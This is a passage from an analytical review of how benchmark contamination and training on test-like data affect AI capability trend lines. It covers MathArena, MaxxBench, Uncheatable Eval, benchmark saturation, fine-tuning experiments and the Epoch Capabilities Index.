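Annual mathematics contests provide new problems that no one has to commission. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on problems from 2025 competitions, usually within hours or days of each contest. It also compared the models' scores on AIME 2025 with those on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year.

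One year's contest may be harder than another's, so the researchers used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. If students at a given percentile scored two points lower in 2025 than in 2024, the score of a model at that level should drop by about the same amount. Many models did better on the 2024 contest than this method predicted, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, exceeded the prediction by about 40 points. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, which may be less common in training data.

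Human results are a better way to compare the difficulty of tests than a writer's judgement, but models and students don't always find the same problems hard. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a few that happened to suit models in 2024 could have raised many models' scores by several points. Such problems can't explain the result for QwQ, because the other models answered them too. The smaller gap on HMMT also suggests that exposure contributed.

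Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found problems similar to eight from AIME 2025 and one from HMMT 2025, so new contests aren't always completely new. These problems were mostly easy and made little difference to the results, but exposure to them would raise scores on the new contest and make the gap between older and newer contests look smaller.

The leaderboard shows a warning sign beside any model released after the contest. This rule is cautious, since some of those models may have training cutoffs before the contest. Under it, a contest provides a clean comparison only for models released beforehand, so each new model has to be tested on a new contest.

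The comparison between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 doesn't separate models by release date, so it doesn't show whether the gap is growing. The HMMT 2025 results give a sense of how large the effect of contamination could be. Models released before September 2024 solved fewer than 10% of the problems, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 88.3%, a rise of more than 4.2 in log-odds in about a year. GPT-5 came out after the contest and may have trained on it, but even an advantage of 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%, would be only 0.8 in log-odds, less than a fifth of the rise. Most of the improvement on these problems must have been real, although some of it may reflect heavier training on contest mathematics.

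### Changing familiar tasks

Altering an existing test takes less work than writing a new one. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced in October 2026, alters DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks from the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks based on active open-source projects. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to those projects, which limits the chance that a model has trained on them.

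MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests two models on both versions.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall, percentage points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 0.63 |
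| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 0.89 |

These drops are much larger than those on GSM1k, but they are harder to interpret. An added requirement can make a task harder even for a programmer who has seen neither version, and the comparison includes no uncontaminated model or human group to measure how much harder.

Brittle skill is another possible cause. A model may have learned habits from similar tasks, such as a standard way of naming files, and may apply them even when they conflict with the instructions. This would be a real weakness, but it could come from training on the test task, without any DeepSWE items. The benchleaking team favours this kind of explanation and treats the falls as a sign that models are overfitted to particular benchmarks.

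Exposure to the original tasks could also produce such a fall, because a remembered solution would fail the altered tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's recall of hidden rules in Terminal-Bench makes this more plausible for that model, but Terminal-Bench is a different benchmark. The similar fall for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could mean that both models were exposed or that the altered tasks are harder. The 2.5-point difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance, since there were 89 tasks and only a few attempts at each.

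Both models are recent, so the results can't show whether newer models' scores fall more. Running Kimi K3 on the same tasks would help, because K3.1 Pro uses the same base model. The extra difficulty should affect both about equally, so a much larger fall for K3.1 Pro would suggest that its later training was the cause. The comparison still wouldn't show whether that training had included the tasks themselves or only similar ones.

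### Predicting newly published text

Another approach does without questions altogether. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, score base models by how well they predict text published after their training. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a compression program can use those probabilities to give likely tokens short codes. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits the program needs to store it. The compression rate is:

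compression rate = 100 × (−Σ log₂ p) / (8 × number of bytes)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. A passage of 1,000 bytes normally takes 8,000 bits, so a model with a compression rate of 6% could compress it to 480 bits. Lower rates are better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

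Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 7,000 samples from July 2026, divided equally among 14 categories such as news, fiction, scientific papers and program code. Gemma 4 31B had an average compression rate of 6.00%, compared with 8.62% for the much smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B. Models with lower rates tended to score higher on MMLU, so compression seems to measure some of what ordinary tests measure.

The method has no answer key to leak and no question format to practise. Recent text can still contain old material, such as quotations or code copied from earlier projects, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee a clean test. The method also favours models with later training cutoffs, which should know more of the names, events and software versions in new text. A trend line of compression rates would therefore reflect both general ability and how up to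 date each model is.

Among models of similar size, compression has improved only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, has a compression rate of 6.79%, compared with 6.80% for the newer Qwen3 8B and 6.59% for the still newer Qwen3.5 9B. Compression measures what a base model learned from text, but much of the recent progress in reasoning and programming comes from later training, so these results do not show that most recent gains on ordinary benchmarks come from contamination.

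Compression could be more useful as a baseline for judging scores on another test. If newer models score higher on MMLU than older ones with the same compression rate, they may have had more exposure to MMLU. They may also have trained more on exam questions in general, so the difference in scores would at most set an upper limit on the effect of leaked questions.

### Whether private tests last longer

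*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and didn't find that private tests stayed useful longer than public ones. Private tests should last longer if leaked items are the main reason that scores on public tests rise until the tests stop being useful. This result is the main evidence against a large role for contamination.

They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level that the test seems to allow. To measure this, they take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and calculate:

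S = exp(−(Δ/SE)²), where Δ = s₁ − s₅

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index S is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to SE. On MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%, with an SE of 3.4 points, so S is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if S is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 were.

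Values of S were similar for the 56 public and 4 private benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues then fitted a regression that also accounted for age, number of items, question format, language and other properties. Age and size were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller tests more saturated. Keeping a test private had no reliable effect. The researchers conclude that benchmark makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful.

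This fits the evidence from GSM1k and the mathematics contests that models have made large real gains. Scores on a private test can reach the ceiling because models have become good at the task, or because developers have trained them on similar material without seeing the test items. Leaked items are therefore unlikely to be the main reason benchmarks saturate.

Four private benchmarks are too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from keeping tests private. Suppose that none of the four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones. Four benchmarks drawn at random from all 60 would also include no saturated ones about 6% of the time, so a simple count could hardly have reached statistical significance whatever the private tests showed. The continuous index carries more information but still relies on the same four tests.

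The study also compares benchmarks at a single point in time, so it doesn't measure how quickly each one became saturated. The link with age is weaker than the regression might suggest. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend in the index was not statistically significant. Older tests have had more time to leak, but their makers also wrote them for weaker models, so they may be more saturated because they are easier.

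The results depend on how the index treats the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number in the standard error, so that very large tests don't dominate. MATH-500's 500 items therefore count as about 22. If all 500 counted, its index would be 0.14 instead of 0.92. Changing this setting across all 60 benchmarks left their ranking largely intact, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same saturation level on a five-level scale.

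The main limitation of S for trend lines is that it measures how close the top scores are to one another, not how fast they have risen. Exposure that raises all the leading models' scores equally can steepen the trend from older models while hardly changing the gaps at the top. Uneven exposure can make a test look less saturated. For example, if the top five models all score 80% on a test with 1,000 items, S is 1. If one of them had trained on the test and scored 88%, S would fall to 0.47.

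A high S doesn't require high scores either, because the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, has an S of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. New or private questions can't give clearly different scores to models that are about equally good.

Keeping test problems private, as with some of SWE-Bench Pro's programming tasks, does not rule out every kind of exposure. Scale AI, for instance, had to send GSM1k's problems to the companies whose closed models it tested. To estimate the bias in a trend, researchers would need to compare how fast the same series of models improved on public and private tests of similar difficulty. That difference could easily be large enough to bias a trend without affecting which tests are saturated today.

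## Training experiments on what exposure does to scores

An analyst who compares scores on an old test and a new one has to guess what the models trained on. Researchers who control the training can instead add test items, or practice questions of the same kind, to the training data of one copy of a model and measure how much its score rises.

### Newer and older models with equal compute

The experiment most relevant to trend lines concerns training on the test task, in which models practise the kind of task a benchmark tests without seeing its actual items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after.

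They chose that date because developers' technical reports began to mention this practice in late 2023. The developers of Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 1.7 included instruction data in the main phase of training, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mix partly based on how trial models scored on benchmarks. Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results.

Newer models often train with more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations in total, and that raises scores by itself. The researchers estimated each model's compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted this equation:

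accuracy = r + b × max(0, log F − f) + θN

F is compute and r is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. Accuracy stays at r until log F passes a threshold f, then rises in a straight line with slope b. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

The newer models' advantage over the older ones was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. On average, they were trained only about eleven months later.

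### Giving every model the same practice

Nobody outside the companies knows how much test-like material most of these models had already been trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all of them, meaning they trained them briefly on chosen data, with enough test-like material to make earlier differences unimportant. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training portions of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. They trained each model on the set three times. Even for the larger set, this comes to only 600 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2.

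Afterwards, newer and older models with the same compute differed by about half a percentage point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the practice, and some rose from guessing to well above chance. The newer models gained little, presumably because they had already had similar practice.

The same fine-tuning can also create the gap. When the researchers fine-tuned copies of only the older models for one pass through the practice data, the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These gaps were slightly larger than the newer models' original leads over the older ones. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals then removed the difference.

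After the fine-tuning, release date no longer mattered, but models with more compute still scored higher, and compute predicted scores more closely than before. The practice had therefore not erased the real differences between models. The researchers also checked whether their settings had favoured older models. When they gave each newer model the learning rate that suited it best, the MMLU difference moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

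The result is less precise for GSM8K than for MMLU. In a longer version of the same paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) estimate how much of the newer models' advantage does not come from practice. The estimate is −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The GSM8K estimate is compatible with a real advantage of about six points, a third of the original gap.

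### Changing the format of the questions

Practice could raise scores by teaching models the subject or by teaching them how to answer. To find out which, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, where newer models had no clear advantage. Each question in both tests has four possible answers, but the usual software doesn't show them to the model as a list. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and picks the most likely one, a method known as cloze evaluation. On MMLU, the model sees all four options, labeled with letters, and has to pick one.

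They then rewrote ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in MMLU's format, and ran MMLU as a cloze test. The table gives the score difference, in percentage points, between newer and older models with the same compute. Where the difference was not statistically significant, the table gives only its size, not which group scored higher.

| Test | Format | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Cloze | 0.1 (not significant) | not reported |
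| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 (not significant) |
| HellaSwag | Cloze | 1.2 (not significant) | not reported |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 (not significant) |
| MMLU | Cloze | 0.8 (not significant) | not reported |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 (not significant) |

The questions and answers are the same in the multiple-choice and cloze formats, so a model that had memorised them should do better in both. Cloze evaluation should especially favour such a model, because it rewards assigning a high probability to the exact text of the right answer. The researchers infer that newer models score higher on MMLU mainly because they are better at the multiple-choice format, rather than because they remember the items or know more.

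This is good evidence that memorised items did not cause the gap between the two groups, but the items may still have been in the training data. ARC and HellaSwag came out in 2018 and 2019, before developers trained any of the 56 models, so both groups may have seen many of the items, and a shared advantage would cancel out. GSM8K, which has the largest gap, has no lettered options to add or remove, so the comparison of formats can't be repeated there. The fine-tuning result still counts against memorisation on GSM8K, since practice on other problems would not have given older models the test's answers.

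Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried five harder tests, and newer models again did better than older ones with the same compute on all of them. The same practice data removed the advantage on GPQA and on MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles in story form. Hugging Face considered contamination unlikely for both tests when it chose them for its leaderboard. But the advantage shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and by 33% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark.

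The practice data may have been a poor match for those two tests. It contained mostly questions with four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, newer models' remaining advantage fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. But it fell by only a third, so newer models may really have become better at the harder material.

#### What the adjustment does to measured progress

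Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best score at each level of compute, first for the older models and then for all of them, and measured the area between the two lines. When every model was given the same practice, that area shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, so most of the apparent progress in that year had come from preparation for the test.

But this is progress per unit of compute. Scores also rise with release date because developers use more compute for each new model, and the adjustment doesn't remove that part of the trend. The adjustment can also hide real improvements. Newer models tend to be smaller and to train on more text, which makes them cheaper to run but should lower their accuracy for the same compute, yet they matched the older models. Llama 3 8B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train and has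 nearly nine times as many parameters.

Training on practice examples can change the shape of a trend as well as its slope. Older models only began to score above chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of training compute. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. A sudden jump in MMLU scores could therefore reflect when developers began to train on question-and-answer data.

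Practice also changes rankings. Adjusting for it moved models by an average of 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K, and moved one by 21 places. Xiao and Cheng found almost no reordering when they replaced test questions with paraphrases, but paraphrasing doesn't change the multiple-choice format, so a model already trained on that format keeps its advantage.

Published trend lines mostly use chat models, which have all been trained to some extent on answering questions. Among 36 such models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern with a smaller gap, so the figures for base models probably overstate the effect on those trends.

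### Reworded test items in Olmo 3

In soft contamination, which falls between practice questions and leaked items, models train on reworded near-copies of test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such near-copies in the training data that Olmo 3's developers have published. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest, about 260 gigabytes of text.

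To find reworded copies, they used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For every test item, they took the 0.1% of training texts with the closest embeddings, picked 100 of those from each training dataset, and had a language model judge whether each text posed the same task or supplied the key idea. A stronger model then rechecked the matches.

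They found at least one near-copy for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in a test drawn from Codeforces. Filters like those developers use would have caught few of these near-copies. The best single method removed 6.5% of the Codeforces near-copies, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces near-copies and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

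The MBPP figure is convincing, because the judge accepted about 40% of all the close matches it saw. The Codeforces figure is less certain. In a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not copies. The second check should have reduced such errors, but even a 1% error rate would produce at least one false match among 100 candidates for 63% of problems. The single closest match was a near-copy for 28.4% of Codeforces problems, which is a firmer figure. The Codeforces figures could also be too low, because the search covered only a small sample of the web text and the first judge missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training text covered part of the problem.

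Most of these near-copies may have been written independently of the tests. One MBPP exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers have written many times. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, notes that people can reinvent a problem independently. This kind of exposure can occur before a test is published, and it should grow more with the size of the training data than with the age of the test.

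#### Effects on copied and uncopied items

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how near-copies affect scores by splitting each benchmark in half and fine-tuning Olmo 3 on near-copies of only one half. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning for the training examples. Each benchmark had a different test in a related area as a control. The table shows accuracy in percent. The results for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, are for paraphrases, the simplest kind of near-copy, and those for MuSR are for the kind least like the original.

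| Benchmark and training | Copied half | Other half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, near-copies | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, near-copies | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
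| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, near-copies | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model gained over 20 points on items whose copies it had never seen, as much as on items whose copies it had trained on. It must have learned how to solve this kind of puzzle. Training on texts with similar embeddings that were not copies barely changed the MuSR score, so exposure to the broad topic was not enough to produce the gain.

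Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gain reached the rest of the benchmark but not the control. The evidence that it did not reach the control is weak. Olmo 3 scores close to guessing on the control for MuSR, a set of detective puzzles, so an improvement in reasoning might not show. The control for ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge, is a poor match because it asks about school science. On MBPP, where the control is a good match, training on near-copies raised the score on that control, HumanEval, by almost 12 points. Separately, the ZebraLogic results are compromised because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of that test, an error that its developers have since fixed.

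Most of the usual checks miss a gain that spreads evenly across a benchmark. Searching for items the model can recite would not detect it, nor would comparing scores with those on a private half of the same test, because scores on both halves rise together. A rebuilt test like GSM1k would also miss the gain if practice on GSM8K's kind of problem helped equally with the new problems.

#### A more realistic dose

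The first experiments trained models almost entirely on copies. To create a more natural mixture, the researchers estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are near-copies of any given item. They then made 10,000 fine-tuning examples for three base models and replaced 500 of them with near-copies of 125 MuSR items, four for each item.

After ten passes through the data, models trained on near-copies of some test items beat models trained on clean data by 13 to 17 points on those items. On the items without copies, the lead was 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B. In the equation with an exposure term, with α = 1, those leads correspond to an E of 0.4 to 0.5 on questions the models had never seen in any form.

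The models' exposure may still have been unrealistically high. The rate comes from simple Python exercises, and the search found no near-copies of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Because all 125 items had copies, MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, and the models trained on them ten times. The Olmo 3 result is also the weakest of the three. After five passes there was no difference on the uncopied items, and more than half of the later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

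### How contamination fades as training continues

For all of these models, the copies came at the very end of training. Most web text comes much earlier, with billions or trillions of tokens still to follow. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models from scratch to test whether the effect of early exposure lasts. They pooled the questions from seven benchmarks, inserted some at random points in the training text between 4 and 144 times each, and held out 10,000 others. They also removed near-duplicates so that no held-out question closely resembled an inserted one.

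The table shows accuracy for four model sizes, each trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, called Chinchilla after the model that popularised it, gives the best result for a fixed amount of compute. The last column gives the effect of four copies in log-odds.

| Parameters | Never inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies | Effect of 4 copies, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
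| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% | 0.24 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% | 0.44 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% | 0.64 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% | 0.65 |

Including four copies of a question in the training data raised the larger models' scores more than twice as much as the smallest model's. A constant amount of leakage could therefore bias the slope of a trend line if newer models gain more from it. However, the effect levels off between the two largest sizes, and the pattern may not hold for models a hundred times larger.

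Training on more text shrinks the gain from exposure. When the smallest model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, 12 copies of the test questions raised its score by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the copies made no detectable difference. Many recent models are in this range. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on over ten times the Chinchilla amount.

Bordt and colleagues put all the copies of the benchmark questions into one early stretch of training, then continued with clean text. The score advantage from the copies shrank steadily. After another five Chinchilla amounts of data, it had disappeared even for questions that had appeared 144 times. They repeated the test on a larger scale with OLMo-7B, inserting four copies of every question from four benchmarks partway through its training. Scores rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training,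 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about two points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. A change made at step t₁ then has only this fraction of its original size left at step t₂:

w = (1 − γλ) multiplied by itself once for each step from t₁ to t₂

Here γ is the learning rate, which may vary from step to step, and λ is the weight decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use it as a conservative estimate for models too large to retrain. It suggests that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The Llama figure relies on an assumed weight decay, since Meta did not state the value.

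Forgetting has limits that matter for real training. When the model kept seeing the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, the effect of contamination stopped fading before it reached zero. Copies spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than copies bunched at the start or the end, and a test copied widely across the web would be spread roughly evenly. Developers also lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the model forgets little of what it sees last. The leaks in Soofi S and Kimi K3.1 Pro both happened in the later stages of training.

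### Models trained on one year of the web

None of these experiments shows how much benchmark exposure models get from the ordinary web. A set of eight models with 4 billion parameters each comes closer. They were trained in the same way, each on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) used them mainly to study how models acquire knowledge, but also checked whether benchmarks had leaked into the data.

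ARC came out in 2018, HellaSwag and WinoGrande in 2019, PIQA (a test of practical common sense) in 2020, and MMLU in 2021. If copies then spread on the web, models trained on later years should find the right answers more likely, and the improvement should begin at a different time for each test. This makes it possible to use a staggered difference-in-differences, which can be written as:

y = aᵢ + bₜ + δR

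Here y is the result for item i from the model trained on year t. aᵢ accounts for the item's difficulty, and bₜ for anything that makes one year's model better or worse on all the tests. R is 1 if the test was already public that year and 0 if not, so δ is the average effect of publication.

Su and colleagues found no benefit after publication. The models' loss on the correct answers was 0.016 higher, meaning they gave those answers slightly lower probability. Their preference for the correct answer over the alternatives did not change detectably (p = 0.34). Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on the items that differed most from one year's model to the next.

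A search of 55 billion tokens of the training text fits this. Only 2% to 3% of the items shared a 13-word sequence with that text, mostly because the same sentence appeared on a source page such as a WikiHow article. In years with more overlap, the models did no better on the items concerned.

This is the only one of these experiments that follows exposure from year to year while everything else about the training stays the same, which is what a trend line calls for. But it probably misses several kinds of exposure:

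- The models have only 4 billion parameters, and in Bordt and colleagues' experiments larger models gained more from the same copies.
- They are base models trained on filtered web pages. They had no later training on question sets, and no collections of code or datasets, where whole test files are more likely to be.
- Su and colleagues scored answers by likelihood, which is the cloze method. Newer models had no clear advantage on that kind of scoring in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study either.

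The statistical method could also miss a gradual effect. From 2021 onward every test was public, so a plain version of the method compares the newly published MMLU partly with tests that had been out for years. If growing exposure was still raising scores on those older tests, the method would subtract that rise from MMLU's gain and make δ too small. Su and colleagues add that ARC, PIQA and MMLU followed similar trends over the years despite their different publication dates, which makes a large hidden effect less likely. They conclude only that leakage is not the main explanation for their own results.

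### Why the effects differ so much

The measured effects range from more than 20 points to nothing.

| Experiment | What the models trained on | Effect on scores, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Other questions of the same kind, given to older models | +8.6 on MMLU, +22.3 on GSM8K |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Near-copies of half of MuSR, as 5% of fine-tuning data | +13 to +17 on copied items, +10 to +11 on the rest |
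| Bordt and colleagues, small models | Four exact copies, spread through training | +6 to +16 |
| Bordt and colleagues, OLMo-7B | Four exact copies, then more clean text | +17 at first, later about +2 |
| Su and colleagues | Whatever one year of web text contained | No gain detected |

Timing explains much of the range in these results. The largest lasting effects come from material used at the end of training, while exact copies followed by plenty of new text have little lasting effect. The amount of exposure also matters. The web pages used to train the 4-billion-parameter models contained few copies of any item, whereas the fine-tuning experiments supplied thousands of relevant examples.

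The studies also use different baselines. Bordt and colleagues subtract the model's score on questions from the same benchmarks that they kept out of training, which removes any benefit the inserted questions had for the rest of the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues compare with a separate clean model, so their measure includes that benefit. It was small for MBPP, where training on exact copies of half the problems added 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 on the other. For MuSR, almost all of the gain extended to the rest of the benchmark, so Bordt and colleagues' method would not detect it.

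The experiments suggest that stray copies of test questions in web text add little to the scores of models trained on a great deal of data. Training on similar questions late in the process, whether deliberately or accidentally, can add much more. The exposure that biases a trend line is therefore likely to rise more in steps, as developers change how they train their models, than gradually, as tests age on the web.

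For scores near 50% and with α = 1, the advantage of newer base models is equivalent to 0.29 units of ability on MMLU and 0.77 on GSM8K. A step of that size halfway through a six-year trend would make a fitted straight line too steep by 0.07 units a year for MMLU or 0.19 for GSM8K. The effect on the index of Ho and colleagues should be smaller, partly because the index mostly includes chat models.

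### Whether practice counts as bias or ability

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which left runners better prepared. The organisers did not ban the practice, and other athletes eventually adopted it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would likewise train every model on the test task before evaluating it.

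MMLU is meant to test knowledge, and the cloze results indicate that newer models did not know more than older ones with the same compute. The gain from practice on MMLU is therefore a bias, because it makes knowledge appear to have grown. On GSM8K, the gain is real ability, at least on problems of that kind, because the practice problems teach the same skill that the benchmark tests. The fine-tuning results show that older models could have acquired this skill with little extra compute, but they didn't have it when they were released.

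Spiesberger and colleagues raise a broader version of this objection against their own work. Developers may now be trying to cover every common task in training instead of building models that cope with unfamiliar ones. If they succeed, users get a useful system even if its generalization is shallow. The researchers accept this but think people should then say so, because skill on practised tasks may not carry over to unpractised ones.

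A practical way to judge whether a gain reflects skill is to check whether scores on other tests also rise. Training on near-copies of MBPP problems also raised HumanEval scores, so part of that gain was probably programming skill. Training on exact copies raised only the MBPP score, while HumanEval scores fell slightly. A trend line for programming ability should include the first kind of gain and exclude the second. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control test from the same field beside each benchmark, provided that models score well above chance on it.

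Equal practice is harder to arrange for a long trend. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors. An analyst also needs suitable practice data and access to each model's parameters, or at least to a fine-tuning service. For long programming or research tasks, practice data may be expensive or may exist only inside the companies.

Score gains from practice can mislead forecasters even when the ability is real. A model can learn to pick a lettered option only once. A forecaster who fitted a line through MMLU scores from 2022 to 2024 and extended it would be assuming that developers will find a similar gain every year.

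## Keeping old tests in the trend with weights, flags and clean subsets

Giving every model the same practice before testing is too expensive for a trend that covers hundreds of models, so people who build long trend lines mostly rely on existing scores. They have good reason to include old tests, because early models often have few scores from any others, and developers have since retired many of those models, so nobody can run new tests on them.

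### How the Epoch Capabilities Index treats an old test

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the main example of a trend that keeps its aging tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current version. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but it also added older ones because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise. The list still includes MATH Level 5, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI announced in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the coding ability of the strongest models.

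Scores on the added tests come from developers' own reports, and developers choose which results to publish. Epoch AI offsets this with its own evaluations and with independent leaderboards, which include scores whether or not they are flattering. Results can differ widely between sources. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributes the difference to test settings. The slope of a trend can therefore change if the mix of sources changes over time, even if models' exposure to the tests doesn't.

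A model enters the index only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones. The original GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K and 1% of a mock AIME contest, so neither result helps it qualify. Most tests written for today's models are also far too hard for a model from March 2023. If Epoch AI removed the old tests, many early models would no longer qualify, and the trend would start later.

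Epoch AI says that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate their models. It says developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, seem to do this more aggressively, so the index may understate the lead of closed models. If this inflated open models' scores by three points, they would look about two and a half months closer to the frontier at the recent pace of 14 points a year. On its benchmarking site, Epoch AI also warns about contamination, especially for MATH Level 5, because many developers have fine-tuned models on mathematical material that may overlap with it.

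None of these warnings changes a score. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit uses only benchmark results to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty, a slope and a noise level for each test. It has no term for exposure or release date, so it can't correct for either.

#### What gives a test more weight

The fit does weight tests differently, but not by age. Let p be a model's expected score on a test, α the test's slope and σ its noise level. One more unit of capability raises the expected score by about αp(1 − p), and Epoch AI assumes that actual scores scatter around it with a variance of 4σ²p(1 − p). Dividing the square of that rise by the variance gives the approximate weight of the score in estimating the model's capability:

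weight ≈ α²p(1 − p) / (4σ²)

The weight is greatest when p is 50%, but slope matters even more. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If they were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would count about seven times as much as a WeirdML score for a model near that level. *A benchmark is a sensor* links such differences to how much a test's questions vary in difficulty. The more they vary, the wider the range of capability the test covers, but the less precisely it measures any one level.

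Old tests lose influence over the leading models as their scores approach 100%, but this happens because of saturation. A contaminated test on which models still score 60% is not given less weight for being contaminated. The current method also reduces the influence of scores near 100% by less than the least-squares fit of Ho and colleagues did. In that fit, a score of 95% had about 1/28 of the influence of a score of 50%. It now has at least 1/5, so inflated scores near the ceiling matter more.

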